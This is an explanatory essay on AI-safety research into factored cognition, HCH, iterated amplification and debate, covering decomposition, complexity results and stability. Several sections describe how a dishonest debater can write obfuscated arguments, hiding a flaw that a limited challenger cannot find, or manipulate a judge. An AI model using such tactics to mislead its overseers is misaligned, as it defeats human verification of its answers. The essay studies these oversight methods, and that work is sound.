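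Harth read the theorem as a sign that debate behaves well in the limit, because one can describe the outcome without mentioning the debaters. This requires debaters with unlimited ability. A weaker proposer may miss the best tree, which shrinks the set of questions that debate can handle, and a weaker challenger may miss the hardest path, which enlarges it. Harth did not know whether the two effects cancel. The theorem is also closer to a restatement of the hypothesis than to evidence for it, since it provides no information about which answers lie in D for any actual person.

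There is a general reason to think D is large for mathematics. Every step of a formal proof applies one of a small number of rules, so a judge who can check a single application has, in principle, an explanation of everything that has a formal proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the natural way to divide a proof: take the full record of a computation that checks it, claim that each half of the record is correct, and keep halving until a single step is left. The length of the proof hardly matters, because even a record of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, too long for anyone to write down, is only 333 halvings away from a single step.

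By this argument, an expert and a patient beginner could have nearly the same D in mathematics, though the expert would need a much shallower tree. But the argument covers only statements that have proofs. As *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) points out, Gödel showed that any formalisation of mathematics leaves some true statements without proofs, such as the consistency of the system itself. If Q includes a question about one of these statements and the judge accepts only proofs in that system, the hypothesis is false for Q.

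### Subproblems and slices

Halving a record until one step remains is a legitimate decomposition, but few people would call the second half of a proof a subproblem. Harth asked what separates solving a subproblem from making an hour's progress, since whatever someone learns in the hour could count as the solution to some problem. His answer was that a good subproblem has a short solution, where length means how much information the rest of the work needs from it. After an hour's thought about a position, a chess player has more ideas about the possible moves than a short message could hold. If she asks how good it would be to move the bishop to e5, the whole result may be "terrible", and she can forget the analysis behind it.

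Harth's other example was a program of 900,000 lines. If a hundred amateurs could each keep writing 50 correct lines an hour, thirty hours a week, they would finish it in six weeks. Harth guessed that it would really take at least twenty times as long, because each piece of code gets harder to write as the program around it grows. If the program divides into three parts of 300,000 lines that interact only through short specifications, the team writing each part has a job barely harder than writing a 300,000-line program. But if the program is divided in the wrong places, each team has to learn much of what the others are doing.

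A proof can hide more or less complexity depending on how it is divided. Harth first split his linear-algebra proof into seven claims, the last of which was that the other six together show that T² + T + I is not nilpotent. To verify that claim, a judge must keep all six in view. Harth then regrouped the proof under three claims: (1) some real number λ and non-zero vector v satisfy Tv = λv, (2) some positive number α satisfies (T² + T + I)v = αv, and (3) the first two claims together imply the result. The algebra that leads from λ to α moves down a level to explain the second claim, and the step about applying T² + T + I repeatedly helps to explain the third.

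To verify the final inference, a judge needs to know that α is positive but not that it equals λ² + λ + 1. If the challenger disputes the second claim instead, the judge can work out α without knowing what "nilpotent" means.

Aksenov and colleagues measured how much detail references to earlier results hide in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each definition and theorem, they compared the length as written, where it can refer to earlier results by name, with the length after replacing every reference with its full content. The written length stayed about the same however many layers of earlier results lay underneath, but the full length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest item expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms.

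Mathlib gets this effect the same way Harth's α does. It constructs the real numbers from infinite sequences, but outside a few files it uses only their properties, so its maintainers could replace the construction. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a theorem to a function in a program, because people who use a theorem depend on its statement and not on its proof.

Mathlib is good evidence that people can build very deep hierarchies out of short pieces, but a short piece may still be difficult. Mathlib is also a selected sample. Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it differs from the rest by compressing well. The answers people have failed to find may not compress well.

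A correct proof can also be divided into less convenient pieces. Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib and two other human-written libraries to four libraries that AI systems wrote with little line-by-line human review. The AI-written proofs contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate facts per theorem that no other proof can use, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. The proofs' purpose may explain part of this gap, since one-off proofs from Mathlib's own community contain 0.89 such facts per theorem.

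For debate, the lack of reuse does little harm. The judge sees only one path through the tree, so repeating an explanation on ten branches doesn't give the judge more to read. The length of the statements would matter more, and it is closer to Harth's idea of a short solution. The difference in length was smaller, with medians of 44 to 49 words and symbols compared with 31 to 35.

### An unmeasured difficulty

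No measure of d exists yet for any real person. A useful measure must predict, before the judge sees a statement, whether she will judge it correctly. If researchers assigned difficulties only after seeing her verdicts, a supporter of the hypothesis could blame every failure on a part with difficulty above 1.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examined assessments of whether an AI system is safe to deploy, which are especially hard to decompose. Some of the pieces are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next one is covertly pursuing its own aims. They think decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but whether this is true of such research is an open question. Even if it is, that would not be enough for Harth's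 hypothesis, which requires pieces that the judge can verify outright.

They suggest experiments on tasks that an expert can mark reliably but a non-expert cannot. Researchers could also use these tasks to roughly estimate d for the non-expert, since they would know independently which of her verdicts were right.

A related problem is that a statement's meaning can depend on earlier statements. Nobody can judge "α is positive" without knowing what α is. One reader noticed that the last statement in a sample debate by Harth used a symbol defined two levels higher up. Harth agreed that a statement is more than the words that express it, and added that statements will tend to get harder further down a tree because they depend on more earlier terms.

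Harth thought that hiding complexity keeps the rise in check here too. The proposer can assert that a function with certain properties exists, and nobody has to say how to construct it unless the challenger disputes the claim. This works only if something forces the proposer to stick to one meaning for each term. Harth relied on cross-examination for that, since it lets the challenger ask what a term means. So d has to include the work of understanding a statement's background, and even a final statement five symbols long may be too hard for the judge.

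### Evidence that is only probable

Ideal Debate requires its judge to be certain, which suits proofs better than other arguments. Most questions outside mathematics depend on evidence that is probably right, so the number of parts in the decomposition matters.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that people would accept if a majority of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. If there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 50 support the claim, one bad paper among the 50 is enough to undo the majority. If the proposer says 66, it takes 17 bad ones. So if there is no real majority, a challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper, whereas with 50 it may have to check every one.

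Harth's score depends only on the hardest statement, so it is the same for both arguments if the papers are equally hard to check. But a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of the 50 papers, with independent errors, should be only about 60 per cent sure that all of them are right. In the scheme Li and colleagues propose, the challenger can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to its parts.

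Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the same idea stability. In their version of debate, the proposer's opponent assigns probabilities to the pieces. An argument is stable if small errors in the parts cause only a limited error in the whole, at most four times as large in the case of the two-thirds majority. The proposer needs only one stable decomposition, but if every decomposition it can feasibly produce is unstable, it loses even when its answer is true. The existence claim therefore requires a decomposition that is stable as well as checkable.

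Both groups defend the restriction by saying that we should distrust an argument that combines many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That seems like a good rule for judges, but it means some true answers will lose.

The parts of a decomposition can also be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate a system is safe and all rely on the same assumption about how such systems work. If that assumption is false, it undermines all ten, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident that the system is safe.

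Suppose each of the 66 papers has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, 17 or more papers will be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. If errors come only in groups of 17, this can happen in about 39 per cent of cases. Stability covers every pattern of errors, so it guarantees only the 39 per cent figure. To justify a lower figure, a judge has to know how the errors are related, and in Harth's terms that knowledge is part of the inference from the papers to the conclusion. She may therefore find the papers easy to check but be unable to check the inference.

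Harth's judge also never errs on a statement below her limit. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn from a judge's verdicts which answers are right. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. For debate, they constructed cases in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times the number the debaters would have made with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, but they mean that debaters may still learn poorly from a judge who is nearly always right about small statements.

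### False answers

The hypothesis implies that a proposer with the right answer can win, but not that one with a wrong answer will lose. To cover dishonest proposers, Harth added false statements to the model and assumed that every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement. A challenger of unlimited ability can then point to a false statement in every round, so the debate has to end on one. The liar wins only if that last statement looks simple and obviously true.

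Harth thought this would be extremely hard to do, yet he suspected that running Ideal Debate literally would be a disaster. A superhumanly capable proposer might only appear to follow the format while manipulating the judge, and the challenger can only point to statements. He wanted the judge to at least be able to stop the debate and declare a winner.

An example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on debate shows how much this argument depends on the challenger's unlimited ability. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose the proposer claims that x is prime. The proposer divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, as Harth assumed. Both debaters can use a quick test to establish that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are far harder to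 find.

A challenger that can't find the factors of x has to guess a range and will almost certainly guess wrong. The debate then ends on a true statement, such as that a particular number does not divide x. The judge verifies it, and the false answer that x is prime wins. The existence version still holds for this question, because explaining the true answer, that x is composite, takes little more than the two factors and a multiplication. A judge who knows only her times tables can check that multiplication piece by piece.

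Less capable liars use simpler methods. *Writeup*, a progress report on debate as a safety method, found that in free-text debates between people, the dishonest side could often avoid giving precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. The rigid format of Ideal Debate prevents these tactics because the challenger chooses the topic of every round.

### Testing one tree at a time

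Once the person, the question and the rules are fixed, somebody can test a single tree. For the regrouped linear-algebra proof, one particular newcomer would try to verify each statement at the bottom, with whatever definitions it needs. If she manages all of them, the hypothesis is true for her and that question, regardless of whether a professor or a machine made the tree. A sceptic can say in advance which statement she will fail on, and a supporter can reply by explaining that statement further.

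We would need a way to predict d to generalize from the trees that have been tested to the questions that matter. Somebody would also have to produce the trees for those questions, and Lechner and colleagues point out that the proposer may have a winning strategy but no way to learn it.

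## Can the people in the tree find it?

A question can have a good decomposition that nobody in the tree would think of. The search version of the hypothesis is that the people will find one and use it. Harth states this version for HCH as the claim that, for a given person h, time limit t, message channel ℓ and set of questions Q, the HCH tree with h, t and ℓ answers every question in Q correctly.

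Each copy of h has time t to answer one question. Replies from her helpers arrive immediately, so waiting uses none of that time. Her own answer must have a form that ℓ permits.

In HCH, the person in the tree decomposes the problem, so a fuller formal model would need a theory of how people solve problems. Harth gave up on a fuller formal treatment for this reason. In Ideal Debate, the judge acts only at the end, so a model can replace her with a list of difficulties.

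He did suggest a way to think about the missing part, which is to ask how much work a person would still have to do if she had a machine that solved any problem slightly easier than hers. In long multiplication she would have very little left to do, however long the numbers were, because she would only have to request the partial products and then their sum. If the work left to her in finding a proof keeps growing with the proof's difficulty, then for any time limit there are proofs the tree can't find, no matter how many people it contains.

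### One good explanation among many

Harth's toy case, in which a person looks at 100 explanations picked at random, can also show what helpers add. Suppose only one of 10,000 explanations is easy enough for her to use. Alone, she finds it 1 per cent of the time.

She can also pass the whole question to helpers. If 100 of them each look at 100 random explanations, chosen independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With a thousand helpers it is nearly certain. But the helpers are copies of one person reading the same question, so their choices may not be independent. If they all think of the same 100 explanations, a thousand helpers do no better than one. If she can instead number the explanations and give each helper a different batch, 100 helpers will cover all 10,000, and one of them will succeed.

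So a large tree can easily handle 10,000 candidates if somebody can list them. Real explanations don't come in a list, and there are vastly more of them. People find good ones because what they already know guides their search. Harth's objection to HCH is that the people in the tree will often know too little to search usefully.

### Good questions come from earlier answers

Harth compares Hannah, who is at the top of an HCH tree and has an hour, with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years, and argues that both decompose problems. Someone who works out 12 × 17 in their head and writes down each thought will probably write 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend will ask themselves what her hobbies are, and later perhaps what she has complained about recently. In ordinary thinking, subproblems come up one at a time, and each answer affects what the person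 asks next.

The lone thinker has time to go through this cycle millions of times, and Hannah doesn't. Harth calls this the **alternating problem**. His argument has four premises:

1. Solving a hard problem takes many rounds of asking something and learning from the answer.
2. The quality of the next question depends on how well the person already understands the problem.
3. A person in the tree has time for only a limited number of rounds.
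4. Helpers can't choose the questions for her, because finding the right ones is about as hard as solving the problem.

If all four are true, everyone in the tree answers correctly up to some level of difficulty, because their helpers do. Above that level, a person can't build up enough understanding in the time she has, even when every helper's answer is perfect.

Harth supports the claim about understanding with everyday cases. A chess player studies several lines before she notices that one enemy bishop keeps trapping her queen, and only then asks how to deal with the bishop. A woman who needs a microphone for a Zoom call thinks about ways to get one, remembers that her phone has one, and asks whether Zoom runs on phones. His own sequence developed the same way. He first wrote a post on what questions are about, then one on a different subproblem. Both turned out to be bad subproblems,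 which he says he could not have known without writing the posts.

Harth also argues that if people could always come up with another useful subproblem, and another if that one was too hard, nobody would ever get stuck. When he is stuck, he is waiting for a new angle on the whole problem, not for the solution to a known subproblem. He suspects that finding the decomposition may be most of the work of thinking. His experience is evidence about one person's mind, though many readers will recognise the feeling.

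### What the growth model shows

Harth made the argument more exact with a small model, in which a number represents a person's progress on a question. She solves the question when the number reaches the question's difficulty. Harth then asked how much one answer adds to her progress.

It can't be a fixed fraction of the difficulty, because then every problem would take about the same number of questions. Harth tests this on three problems. The first is to write 1/(a + bi) as an ordinary complex number, and a student who asks how to make the denominator real is almost finished. The second is the exercise about T² + T + I, where asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step. The third is whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was unproved when he wrote. Asking about the known gaps between primes barely helps a student solve it.

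Harth therefore assumed that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress already made. Someone whose progress starts at 1 reaches (1 + c)ⁿ after n questions.

Suppose c is 0.1 and Hannah has time for 50 questions. She reaches 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The lone thinker spends only a few seconds on each question and gains a thousandth as much from it. She has made almost no progress after 50 questions, but she catches up with Hannah after about 48,000 and reaches about 10⁴³ after a million.

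The size of the gap between 117 and 10⁴³ has no meaning, because only comparisons between difficulties matter in Harth's work on debate. Anyone may relabel the scale as long as the order stays the same. If we take logarithms, each person can still solve the same problems, but Hannah now reaches 4.8 and the lone thinker 100. Each answer adds a fixed amount on this scale, so who gets further depends only on the number of questions multiplied by the gain from each. Hannah gains about a thousand times as much per question, but the lone thinker asks 20,000 times as many and so gets about twenty times as far.

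The result therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Harth is right that there is a ceiling for any fixed time limit, but in his own model, Hannah would need 1,050 questions instead of 50 for the tree to get as far as a lone thinker gets with a million. If 50 questions fill an hour, that takes 21 hours.

The model also treats an answer's value as independent of the tree that produced it. Hannah's helpers have trees below them, so she can ask much larger questions than the lone thinker could answer in a few seconds. Harth allows for this with a single adjustment, making her gain per question a thousand times greater. If the gain kept rising as the tree grew, the ceiling would rise too. He warns that real progress comes in jumps and that the model is only approximate.

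Hannah could also get around the limit on rounds by using her last few minutes to write down everything she has found and asking a helper to carry on from there. That helper could do the same, and the chain could continue for a million questions. Ought's formal description of the workspace, in which workers have no memory, already works like this. The chain does worse than the lone thinker only to the extent that the notes leave something out.

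### What the notes leave out

Harth calls this second obstacle the **translation problem**. Anything one person in the tree learns has to be written down before it reaches another, who then has to understand it from the text. If a subtree works for a thousand hours for Hannah, she gets its reply but none of its experience. Information is also lost on the way down, because a question can include only part of what the asker knows. The argument assumes that people learn things while working on a problem that won't fit into a message, and that their later choices depend on those things.

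This rules out skills that take long practice, and it also means that people in the tree may throw away their best findings. Suppose Hannah asks a helper a question, and the helper asks someone else a smaller one whose answer matters more for the whole problem than what Hannah asked. The helper, who doesn't know the whole problem, uses that answer but leaves it out of the reply to Hannah. Harth believes that Ideal Debate, the central concept of his sequence, began as a footnote, and in a tree it might have remained a footnote.

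Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies theories of the brain, raised a similar worry in a discussion of Harth's posts. He thinks of understanding as a huge number of small routines that do nothing until something triggers them. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because the exceptions, such as file paths and code that draws a window on the screen, trigger separate routines.

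Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where one member speaks up only when somebody suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. Factored cognition, he says, is like arriving at the meeting, presenting a report and leaving. For this reason, he was "cautiously pessimistic". Harth said he had reached much the same conclusion, but that the problem might still be solvable.

Even when helpers can contact each other, as in strong HCH, Hannah will go back to the helper who tried the idea last week only if it occurs to her. She could instead show every new idea to everyone who has worked on the problem so far. With a thousand earlier helpers and 50 ideas, that means 50,000 consultations, which a large tree could handle. Each helper would still need a written account of where things stand, and would have to recognise from it that her experience is relevant.

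Vaniver (2019) suspected that big thoughts need big contexts, and said experiments could test this. If each answer is limited to a page, or to what a person can write in ten minutes, nobody can send back a 300-page set of instructions. Helpers can assemble a long report from parts that others wrote, but then no one reads the whole, and people may pass nonsense along without noticing.

Vaniver was also bothered that people in different branches of the tree can't talk to each other, so they repeat each other's work. A car designer works on each part separately but revises the parts as the requirements of the others become clear. In a tree, the person designing the brakes learns that the car has become heavier only if that information passes up to a common ancestor and back down, and by then they have already submitted their answer and left. Shared memory would partly solve this, and Vaniver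 thinks most human reasoning needs something like it. But isolation makes each step easy to oversee, and a shared record lets one helper affect another's work in ways the person supervising them can't easily follow.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some people solve problems without any visible steps. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shah raised the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a 2019 forum post, retells the usual story about him. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and the number of the house? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the problem for every such street. When asked how, he said that on hearing the problem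 he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

Such an answer is easy to check. On a street of 288 houses, the house is number 204, and the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. The forum post makes the same distinction between checking and finding for Ramanujan's work in general. Mathematicians have verified most of his results step by step, but the post gives no reason to expect that explicit verbal steps would have produced them.

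Harth thinks this case is less special than it looks. When someone catches a ball, the brain must do something equivalent to predicting its path, and the catcher has no idea how it does this. People don't experience working out that 8 × 5 is 40 either. In Harth's view, all thinking consists of single steps whose workings are hidden, and people call a result intuition when they can't explain it afterwards. If a mathematician has a hunch that a conjecture is true and finds a proof two minutes later, she will cite the proof from then on, although the hunch came first.

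This removes the mystery but doesn't help the tree. The tree can't break up the single steps its people take, so it is limited to the steps they can already take. Ramanujan could take steps that most people could not replicate in a month of work, so a tree of Ramanujans could take steps that a tree of ordinary people could not. The search version can therefore be true for one person and false for another, even with the same questions, time limit and channel.

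The forum post raises a concern about supervising an AI system that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. The tree would need to know whatever the system knows, including why it expects a result to be true. One commenter suggests that the people in the tree could study the system, work out why its methods succeed and then use those methods themselves. But the commenter doubts that they could do this efficiently, because the work required may grow much faster than the computation they are trying to understand. To be cautious, the tree could, for some uses, reject any computation that it can't understand within a set number of steps, but it would then lose some correct answers.

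### Asking for help with the questions

The most natural reply to Harth is that people in the tree can also delegate the choice of questions. Hannah can ask a helper for the best way to think about a problem before she starts on it. Harth sees no reason to expect a good answer, because if good questions come out of earlier answers, a helper who thinks only about which questions to ask will run into the same limit as Hannah. She also needs this advice throughout, and later on she has to ask, "What should I ask next, given everything I have found so far?" Most of what she has found would have to fit into the message, which brings back the translation problem.

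Vaniver points to a further difficulty with having a model learn to split questions. It is much harder to find out which way of thinking gives the best estimates than to check a single estimate, such as how many golf balls fit into a Boeing 737. A system that judges its own splits may therefore just favor the kind it already makes. New methods are also hard to pass on through messages. A helper who follows any method described in a question is easy to mislead, and the tree can produce nonsense if half of it uses one sound method and half uses another.

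Strong HCH helps with some of this, since Hannah can point the person designing the brakes to the person designing the body. Harth accepts that this deals with missing context but thinks it doesn't solve the other problems he raised. Strong HCH also partly provides the sideways communication that Vaniver wanted, with a similar loss of oversight.

The tree could also store strategies that have worked and reuse them, as Ought planned to do. A library of good questions about a subject would let a newcomer start further along. In Harth's growth model with c at 0.1, starting with ten times the progress is equivalent to asking about 24 questions on top of Hannah's 50. Human experts rely on stored strategies, so this is probably the most realistic way to raise the ceiling. But somebody still has to discover each strategy, and a newcomer has to recognise which one fits her problem.

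### How much searching should count

In his own reply, Shah pictures a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, and he doesn't expect even a billion people to reason like one individual. With so many people, some can pursue ideas that look hopeless, and the rest need only notice the few that work. If he is right, Harth's reports of getting stuck are poor evidence about the tree, because they describe one person working alone.

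Harth's argument therefore depends on his ban on brute force. The alternating problem disappears if brute force is allowed, but the ceiling is hard to avoid without any large-scale search.

Even 2¹⁰⁰ people can't try everything, however. If each looks at 100 candidates, together they get through about 10³², which is the number of possible sixteen-character messages in an alphabet of 100 symbols. An explanation usually needs several hundred characters, so the people in Shah's tree would also need guidance towards promising candidates. Most of the real disagreement concerns searches that are neither one person's thinking nor blind enumeration.

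The street puzzle shows what a guided search might look like. A tree can find the 288 houses by brute force, since there are only 451 possible streets to check. It can then search for other lengths that work, which gives 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681. Without any flash of genius, someone looking at this list may notice that each number from the third on is six times the one before, minus the one before that, plus 2. Helpers can test the rule on longer streets before anyone proves it. Shah similarly suggested on the podcast that a tree with enough computation might discover intuitions that work in practice and then trust them. But patterns in Ramanujan's other work may be much harder to spot in a list of examples.

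Shlegeris objected that iterated amplification can't make use of a search over search strategies. The trained model has to do what the tree does with far less computation, which is possible only if the problem never needed such a large search. Shah accepted that limit but replied that if a person can solve a problem almost instantly, an efficient method must exist, and that whether training would find it is an open question.

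Ramanujan's brain shows that some compact procedure produced his results, but the argument covers only problems that someone has solved by sudden insight. Developers want the tree for questions that no person can answer, which may have no compact procedure. Both sides could settle part of their dispute by naming a trained model of a given size and asking which searches it can imitate. Neither Harth's ban on brute force nor Shah's estimate of the tree's size specifies such a model.

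### A forecast that nobody tested

Harth concluded that an HCH tree without brute force would not be superintelligent, and he turned this view into his 85 per cent forecast about Ought and the hardest textbook exercise.

Ought has published no attempt at such an exercise. Its experiments with groups of people used other tasks, and it later turned to language models. The forecast has held so far, but the lack of a published attempt is not evidence about whether decomposition works. Harth had partly allowed for this, noting that a demonstration might be hard to set up even if the method worked.

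A more informative test would give one hard exercise to three sets of newcomers. One person works on it for twenty hours. Forty people take thirty minutes each in sequence, and each leaves notes for the next. Another forty work as a tree with the same time limit. The people working in sequence can ask as many rounds of questions as the person working alone, but they have to put everything they learn in writing. If they do as well as that person and the tree does badly, the alternating problem is the more likely cause. If the sequence and the tree both do badly, too much is getting lost in the notes.

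## Do amplification and debate rest on the same claim?

Christiano and Irving forecast that iterated amplification and debate would probably both work or both fail. If they are right, evidence for one of Harth's two hypotheses is also evidence for the other.

### The case for a single hypothesis

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, divides amplification into three components: an Answerer, a Questioner that breaks questions into subquestions, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer does the job of a debater and the Checker does the job of the judge. The Questioner matches neither role, because it learns by imitating the subquestions people ask, while a debater learns by trying to beat an opponent. Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, which would make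 it a kind of debater.

The two schemes also make similar demands on people. Debate works only if lying to the judge is harder than refuting the lie, and basic amplification works only if lying is harder than exposing the lie with questions a person would think of. With an adversarially trained Questioner, the questions no longer have to be ones a person would think of.

Harth sees a larger gap. He thinks it is almost fair to say that Ideal Debate is HCH plus a decomposition oracle, an imaginary device that gives each person in the tree the best way to split their question. With the oracle, the record of an HCH tree working on a proof would look like a Debate Tree, the proposer's plan in Ideal Debate. Without it, the record would be much larger and less elegant. So HCH can fail where Ideal Debate succeeds, on any question with a good decomposition that nobody in the tree would find. It is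 hard to construct a case where HCH succeeds and Ideal Debate fails, because if an HCH tree reaches the right answer by steps its people can verify, the proposer can use the record as its Debate Tree.

Christiano and Harth disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by amplification. Christiano means any procedure that makes an agent more capable and that developers can alternate with training, and he doesn't consider the human essential. A developer could therefore give Hannah a model that suggests subquestions, whereas in Harth's HCH she can consult only copies of herself. The "both or neither" forecast is much more plausible for amplification with a trained Questioner than for HCH.

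Even when people can find the pieces, debate needs a shallower tree than amplification. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare two at a time. In a debate, one side names a destination, the other names a better one if there is one, and the judge makes a single comparison. Amplification needs about ten levels of comparisons, like a knockout tournament.

### What the complexity theorems prove

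Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs as the input grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains many problems for which every known algorithm takes exponential time.

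Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge who watches optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Their proof uses the standard result that every such problem can be rewritten as a statement alternating "there is" with "for all".

A small game shows how such a statement becomes a debate. Five counters lie on a table. Alice and Bob take turns removing one or two, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Alice can force a win if

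there is a move x₀ such that for all moves x₁ there is a move x₂ with x₀ + x₁ + x₂ = 5

where each move is 1 or 2. The statement is true. Alice takes two counters, and whatever Bob takes from the remaining three, she takes the rest. Taking one counter first would be a mistake, because Bob could also take one and leave her with three.

In the debate, Alice defends the statement and picks the "there is" moves, while Bob attacks it and picks the "for all" moves. Alice always has a move that keeps a true statement true, and Bob always has one that keeps a false statement false. So when both play perfectly, a single game shows whether the statement is true, and the judge only has to add three numbers, even though there are eight possible games. With 101 moves, there would be 2¹⁰¹ possible games, but the judge would only have to add 101 numbers.

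An HCH tree can settle the same statement without opponents by checking every move, as in the earlier chess example. Irving and colleagues note that PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth. Debate fits the game definition and amplification fits the recursive one. This equivalence is the best formal support for the view that debate and amplification rest on the same claim.

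The match holds only while the tree's depth is polynomial. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, raised his earlier result for weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can decide in exponential time. The increase can be explained by the fact that a short question can refer to a very long computation, since even a question about step 2¹⁰⁰ fits on one line. To learn what a simple machine has in memory cell 7 after step 1,000, a person can ask what was in cells 6, 7 and 8 after step 999, and each helper can ask the same kind of question about step 998. Strong HCH can decide every problem that any algorithm can decide, because people who pass pointers to one another can build a memory of any size. Debate also reaches a larger class, NEXP, which contains EXP, when a debater can cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent.

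None of these results depends on how people think, because the person in the tree is a clerk who applies a given rule without mistakes. The debate theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit each problem, so someone must already have turned the problem into a game. Tracing a 1,000-step program in the way just described takes about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴⁷⁷) helpers at the lowest level, though one person could run the program by hand in an afternoon. Harth excludes trees like this as brute force, and without them the theorems no longer show that the two schemes are equivalent.

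Irving and colleagues also assume that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they call their results only analogies. Limits on the judge's time matter less than these assumptions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that whatever debate can efficiently decide, it can decide with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes down the result of every step of a computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a billion elementary steps, the judge reads about 33 bits, or roughly four characters of text. Finding the wrong step is the hard part, and the theorem assumes an all-powerful debater who can do it.

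### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. One example is the earlier case of a debater who claims that a huge composite number is prime and divides its possible factors into ranges.

In a simple model of this problem, Alice's false claim rests on two subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The false subclaim rests on two more in the same way, and so on for ten levels. The complete argument has 1,024 final statements, of which one is false. Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is wrong, but he has to guess at every level, so he reaches the false statement about once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the debate ends on a true statement and the judge rules for Alice.

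Honest debaters face the reverse problem. Suppose Alice's argument is valid and all 1,024 final statements are true, but a dishonest Bob insists that it contains a mistake and says he can't find it. The judge again sees a long argument, a true statement at the end, and an opponent who says the error is somewhere else. She must either trust arguments like this, in which case liars will win, or distrust them, in which case some good arguments will lose.

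A liar can write such an argument without cryptography. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues from it to the answer, and repeats the procedure. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has a stock of false assumptions from which almost anything follows. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Barnes said they had not firmly established this by experiment, but she still thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

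A good decomposition may well exist for all the questions above, but the problem means that the judge may still be unable to use it. When the challenger fails to find a false statement, the judge infers that there isn't one, which is safe only if the challenger would have found it. A challenger with unlimited ability would. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can essentially trust only what the debaters' own computing power can verify. In complexity terms, the reach of debate falls from NEXP to MA, roughly the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast randomised algorithm can check.

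Barnes and Christiano thought the problem also limited iterated amplification. A model may know something through a shortcut that people can't follow, while the explanation people can follow depends on questions the model can't answer. Hannah can then write a sound set of subquestions and still get no useful answers from her assistant. Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model keeps because it worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model would have to claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on, but the model has no record of those results.

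This gives Christiano's forecast some support, though unwelcome, because one defect damages both amplification and debate. But the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, as usually stated, doesn't cover whether anyone can locate a flaw.

### Debates that limited debaters can win

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one remedy, in which Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one wrong step, and a person judges that step. Bob can find a wrong step by going through the argument in order and predicting how a person would judge each step. The honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

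They also covered judges who disagree with one another. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

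The number of ratings this takes grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer can change when people's judgements change slightly. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings to settle one objection, although the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than needed in practice.

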